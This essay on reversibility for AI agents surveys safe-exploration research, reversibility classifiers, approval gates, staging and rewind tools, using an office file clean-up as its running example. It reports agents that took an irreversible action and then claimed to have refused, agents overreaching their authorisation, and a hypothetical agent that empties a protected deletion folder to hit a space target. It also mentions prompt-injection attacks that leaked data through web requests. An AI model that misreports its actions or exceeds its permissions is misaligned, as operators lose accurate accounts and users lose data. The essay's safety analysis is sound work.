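Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, replace the usual assumption that an agent can recover from any mistake with a rule. The agent may follow an exploration plan only if it could still return to its starting point whenever someone recalls it, with at least a chosen probability *δ*:

average chance of getting home from wherever the recall finds the agent ≥ *δ*

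The average covers every version of the surroundings that the agent thinks possible, and a single return plan has to serve for all of them. Suppose two versions are equally likely, the way back is up in one and left in the other, and a wrong turn is final. A way back exists in both versions, but any plan has only a 50% chance of working, so the trip would break a 90% rule.

Deciding whether any plan satisfies the rule is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter rule that a computer can check in two steps. The program first finds the best route home from every state and estimates its chance of success, subtracting a margin wherever the agent is unsure of the surroundings. It then picks the most informative exploration plan that keeps this reduced estimate above *δ*. After each move, it updates its map and repeats both steps.

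They tested the method on a simulated rover, using height data from an area of Mars measuring two kilometres by one. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could easily enter a crater and never get out.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty about the terrain | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
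| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The rover with no requirement learned the least, because it soon got stuck in a crater. Caution helped the rover do its job here, although the strictest setting also left much of the area unexplored.

Moldovan and Abbeel also show that a list of forbidden actions isn't enough, because the same action can be part of a safe plan or an unsafe one. If the architecture practice has two copies of the lease, it can safely delete either but not both. A program that counted the copies only once, at the start of the night, might approve both deletions.

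### Training a second policy to put things back

Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, train an agent to undo its own work. The agent learns two policies, or rules for choosing actions. The forward policy learns the task, and the reset policy learns to restore the starting state. If the reset policy earns 1 for a successful reset and 0 for a failure, its expected reward after an action is simply its chance of putting things back. Training then works like this:

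1. The forward policy proposes an action.
2. The reset policy estimates its chance of restoring the start after that action.
3. If the chance is too low, the program cancels the action and the reset policy takes over.
4. If the reset policy fails a set number of times in a row, a person resets everything by hand.

The number of manual resets measures how often the agent got into a state it couldn't leave. On a task where a simulated arm could knock a puck out of its own reach, the method needed half as many manual resets as ordinary training and eventually earned the same reward. For a simulated running robot near a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many and earned more reward. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78%.

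The method reduces permanent failures without preventing them all, since an untrained reset policy can't yet predict which actions it can't undo. Eysenbach and colleagues can compensate by training several estimators and cancelling an action if any of them predicts a poor chance of undoing it. But learning still requires a person who can repair the damage, and nobody could restore the only copy of the lease.

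### Learning from the order of events

Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* explains that judging whether an action is reversible is hard for agents because it requires knowing how the environment behaves, and a standard learning agent doesn't have a good enough model of it. *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), by Grinsztajn and colleagues, gets around this with the easier task of determining which of two observations came first.

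One program records an agent's experience, takes pairs of observations from the same run, and trains a neural network to put each pair in order. In a room with a vase, the agent sometimes moves from left to right and sometimes from right to left, so the network can't reliably order observations that differ only in the agent's position. But it can learn that the vase is always whole before it is broken. When the network assigns a very high probability to the present state coming before the state an action would lead to, the program treats the action as irreversible. It can then subtract a penalty from the agent's reward during exploration, or reject the action and make the agent choose another.

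This method needs no human labels and no list of states, unlike exact relative reachability. In simple synthetic tasks, agents that used it to reject actions never failed and caused no side effects, even without access to the task's reward.

The order of events is only a clue, though. If staff often move drawings into an archive folder and never move them back, the network will classify archiving as irreversible. *Learning to Undo* (2025) also criticises the method for comparing only events close together in time, which can miss a long route back, and for using one threshold everywhere. Its alternative counts how often the agent returned to a state within a set number of steps. This is more direct, but it requires letting the agent try the action first.

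A person can also supply the labels with little effort. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses binary search to find the moment when a run became irreversible. If the agent is stuck after 1,000 steps, the person says whether it was already stuck at step 500, then checks the middle of whichever half contains the change. About ten answers are enough to label the whole run, provided a stuck agent stays stuck.

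### Can a language model tell in advance?

A language model already knows that shredding a document is permanent, but it may not know enough about a particular action to tell whether it can be undone. *POLAR* (2026) describes a simple alternative to its own method, in which a model is given a tool's name and the details of the call, then answers "reversible" or "irreversible". For the lease, the model would see only a delete command and a file name, so it would have to guess no matter how well it reasoned.

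*POLAR*'s own method searches for later calls that would reverse or compensate for an action. Each known relationship between two tools has a weight, *w*. An action scores *w* if a later call exactly reverses it, and *w* × (1 − loss) if a later call compensates for it, where the loss is what compensation can't restore. For example, if a refund has a weight of 0.9 and a loss of 0.2, the payment scores 0.72. Any action that affects outsiders or irreversibly uses something up scores 0. A gate can then block calls below a chosen score, though the score is only as good as the weights and relationships people have written down.

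These judgments seem far from settled. Waghmare and Sufi assigned their five reversibility classes to 536 tools, with AI assistance. Sufi then re-rated a sample of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the originals, while 67 were more cautious and six were less so. The match rate doesn't measure accuracy, because nobody established which ratings were right and the second set wasn't independent. Many disagreements came from different assumptions about who might see a change or who could reverse it. Others came from mistakes, such as the AI rating a browser search tool as having no effect because it missed an option for writing the results to a file.

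Labels supplied by tool developers don't reliably identify a tool's class either. For 118 of 481 tools, the label implied a different class from the one Waghmare and Sufi assigned. For 20 of these, a gate relying on the label would have skipped an approval that their class required.

It is also unclear how much work good labels would save the person approving actions. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs without attacks, a gate using their classes requested approval 1,904 times, and a simpler gate that mainly distinguished reading from writing requested it 1,895 times. In 29 runs with successful attacks, the class-based gate stopped the harmful action in all 29, while the simpler gate stopped it in 18. This improvement came entirely from treating web page requests as a way to leak data. The agent in these recordings used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now well out of date.

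Recognising a problem is useful only if it happens in time. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents know when not to act, using paired tasks so that an agent that always acts or always refuses gets no credit. Some agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. An operator who read only the final message would believe the agent had not acted.

### Simulating the outcome first

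An agent can also try to predict what an action will do. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) points to web agents that use a model to simulate a click before making it, because nobody can undo a submitted form or a sent message on a live site.

*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) explains that such a simulation can hide rare disasters by averaging outcomes. Suppose a robot can cross thin ice to reach its goal. It succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise falls through a metre from the goal, so on average it ends up 0.2 metres away. A safe detour leaves it two metres short, but it can still walk the rest. A planner that compares average distances chooses the ice, even though the robot falls through one time in five. The proposed planner instead samples several possible futures for each plan, counts those in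 which the goal can no longer be reached, and lets the plan change with what the robot observes on the way.

Running a computer command on a disposable copy of the system is usually better than having a model predict its effects. In tests of the Caper gate, a reviewer that saw the real effects of a trial run blocked far fewer harmless tasks than one that saw a model's predictions. Predictions are therefore most useful for actions that nobody can test first.

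### Four ways to supply an undo

A snapshot records a system's state so that software can restore it later. Snapshots suit files and databases that only the agent is changing. If colleagues are changing them too, restoring a snapshot can erase their work. Waghmare and Sufi got better results with a three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version. When the agent's edit and a colleague's were in separate paragraphs, the merge removed the agent's and kept the colleague's. When the edits overlapped, it left the decision to a person.

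Delayed deletion hides an item immediately but erases it only after a waiting period. The clean-up job's holding folder and Railway's 48-hour delay both work this way.

Staging holds a change back until someone or something has checked it. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that treats a whole task as one transaction. The agent changes a shadow copy of the local data, while messages and other external actions wait in an outbox. The system checks everything together before committing any part, which can expose a violation spread over several steps that look harmless. The real state may change during the wait, so the last check has to happen at the moment of commitment.

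A compensating action, such as refunding a payment, makes up for a change without fully undoing it. The customer has still gone without the money for a while, and the bank may keep its fee. Waghmare and Sufi caution that the existence of a refund command doesn't show that it covers all the consequences.

These methods fail in different ways, so the choice depends on the action. The practice can take a snapshot before reorganising folders and delay erasing old files. Emails to clients should go to an outbox, since a snapshot of the mail program wouldn't bring back a message a client has already read.

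### GoEx: act first, check afterwards

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for building undo into the software that carries out a model's actions. They argue that people often find it easier to judge the result of generated code than to check the code before it runs. Waiting to judge the result is safe only if the person can reverse a bad one or has limited the damage beforehand. They call the second safeguard damage confinement, and an example is letting an assistant read emails but not send them.

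GoEx offers two kinds of undo. In the first, a language model writes a reverse command for each action. GoEx tests the pair on a small copy and, for calls to online services, records whether the reversal worked so that it can reuse the command. In the second, GoEx relies on existing software, and can hold a database transaction open until the user confirms it or keep earlier versions of files in Git. The second kind gives a firmer guarantee, but the stored versions take up space and an open transaction can make other users wait.

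Patil and colleagues say their philosophy for online services is to let the model be wrong "at most once". That may be acceptable for a misplaced chat message, but one failed reversal is enough to lose the lease. When a mistake would be that serious, developers can restrict the model to actions whose reversals they have prepared themselves. The paper presents a design and doesn't measure how often the generated reversals work.

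### AgentRewind: going back with a note

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent decide when to return to an earlier state. Each time the model makes a decision, the software saves the conversation and the files in the agent's workspace together as a checkpoint. If the agent gets stuck, it can view up to 80 earlier checkpoints, choose one, and write a note about what went wrong. The software restores the files and conversation, adds the note, and lets the agent continue. It takes the results of earlier commands from the log instead of running them again.

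The test used 82 long engineering jobs, each with a hidden checklist. After each failed submission, the agent learned the first requirement it had missed. The table shows in how many jobs the agent met every requirement.

| What happened after a failed submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Agent carried on from where it was | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Agent carried on, with a small model vetting every action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
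| Agent started again with notes | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Agent could rewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

In one job, the agent repaired some software and then ran a tool with the wrong setting, which overwrote six deliberately damaged test files. An agent that carried on couldn't recreate the originals exactly. An agent that started again got the files back but lost its repairs, and failed 26 times. An agent using AgentRewind returned to the moment before the mistake, kept the repairs and finished the job.

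The figure was lower in a direct test of recovery, in which the researchers continued 50 failed runs both with and without rewinding. Agents rescued 30% of the runs with rewinding and 8% without it. The gain was also smaller on an existing benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, where rewinding raised the score from 78.7% to 83.1%.

Rewinding worked much less well when the software restored only the files or only the conversation. When it restored only the files, GPT-5.4 completed 65.9% of the jobs, slightly more than without any rewinding. When it restored only the conversation, GPT-5.4 completed 43.9%, far fewer than without any rewinding, presumably because the conversation no longer described the files accurately.

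Zhuang and colleagues don't report how much time or storage the checkpoints use, but *DeltaBox* (2026) gives some idea of the time. Two existing sandboxes that save a program's memory as well as its files took 0.8 and 1.1 seconds per checkpoint. At about a second each, 300 checkpoints would add five minutes to a run. Restoring took about half a second in these sandboxes, but 14.2 seconds with a method that copied the files back and repeated the agent's earlier actions.

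The results are strong evidence that undo helps an agent finish work when it gets a signal that it has failed. In the clean-up job, nothing reports that the lease is gone, so an agent that considers its work a success has no reason to rewind. AgentRewind also excludes some files from its snapshots by design, including password files, so it wouldn't restore them if the agent deleted them.

### A seven-day delay for the clean-up job

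Suppose the job removes 20 gigabytes a night. With a seven-day delay, the holding folder grows to 140 gigabytes and then stays about that size. At two cents per gigabyte a month, storing it costs $2.80 a month. If the folder is on the same drive as the original files, the job frees no space during the first week, so a practice with a full drive would need to put the folder on another one.

The benefit depends on how soon somebody notices a mistake. If the job follows a link and removes the current drawings, the architects will complain the next morning and the manager can move everything back. The loss of old files can go unnoticed for much longer. The table is based on the assumption that somebody needs a given old file once every two years on average, at an unpredictable time.

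| Delay | Extra storage | Monthly cost | Chance that somebody needs the file before it is erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 40 GB | $0.80 | 0.3% |
| 7 days | 140 GB | $2.80 | 1% |
| 90 days | 1,800 GB | $36 | 12% |
| 1 year | 7,300 GB | $146 | 39% |

So a week's delay would almost never save the lease by itself, but it gives the manager time to look through the list instead of having to answer at 2 a.m. If nobody will look, the practice should keep contracts permanently, which costs very little because scans are small.

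The holding folder also needs protection from the agent. If an agent is told to "free up 200 gigabytes", emptying a large folder of files already marked as unwanted would be the quickest way to finish. So the agent's account shouldn't be able to erase files there or shorten the delay. A separate program, under its own account, should erase files when their time is up. Backups need the same protection. At PocketOS, one request seemed to destroy the database and the backups together.

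### What rollback can't reach

Delaying deletion can't undo a disclosure or a payment to an outsider, and some physical acts are just as permanent. Eysenbach and colleagues give the example of a robot that breaks glasses while learning to clean them. No reset policy can repair the broken glasses.

Rewinding may even lead an agent to repeat an outside action. Suppose an agent emails a client, runs into trouble and rewinds to a point before the email. Its restored conversation no longer shows the email, so unless the note mentions it, the agent may send another. Shah and Kathrotia recommend storing outside the conversation both the approvals and a count of how often the agent has used each one, so that a rollback can't make an old approval usable again.

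Traces of the discarded steps can also survive on the server that runs the model, which may keep the results of earlier processing to save time. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which this leftover data changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases after a rollback, although the request no longer contained the discarded text. Rebuilding the stored data fixed every case.

Other people may also have relied on the change. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's database tests, an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Removing the table made the database look as it had before, but also destroyed the new row. A check that only compared the database before the table was created with the database after it was removed would have shown a perfect recovery.

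### Whether easy undo makes anyone careless

A person who knows that deleted items go to a holding folder may check the list of deletions less carefully, and an agent may take more risks if it can undo its actions. The prompt in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) tells agents that rolling back is "usually cheaper than patching a bad trajectory". This is sensible advice about local files, but an agent could easily apply it too broadly.

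Nobody seems to have measured this effect directly. Zhuang and colleagues compared agents with and without a rewind tool, but they counted completed jobs, not attempted destructive actions. Two earlier findings suggest different answers. Codex's reviewer often cited small or reversible effects when it approved actions it had rated as poorly authorised, so believing that an action can be undone can make a reviewer more lenient. But agents in AuthorizationBench overreached about as often whether or not doing so would cause direct harm, which suggests that they may not adjust their behaviour much to the stakes.

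Researchers could help settle the question by giving agents the same clean-up tasks, telling a random half that every deletion is recoverable for a week, and counting how many valuable files each group tries to delete. They could run the same experiment with people who approve deletions. Until then, the practice could test its own manager by comparing how many invented contracts the manager catches before and after the practice introduces the holding folder.
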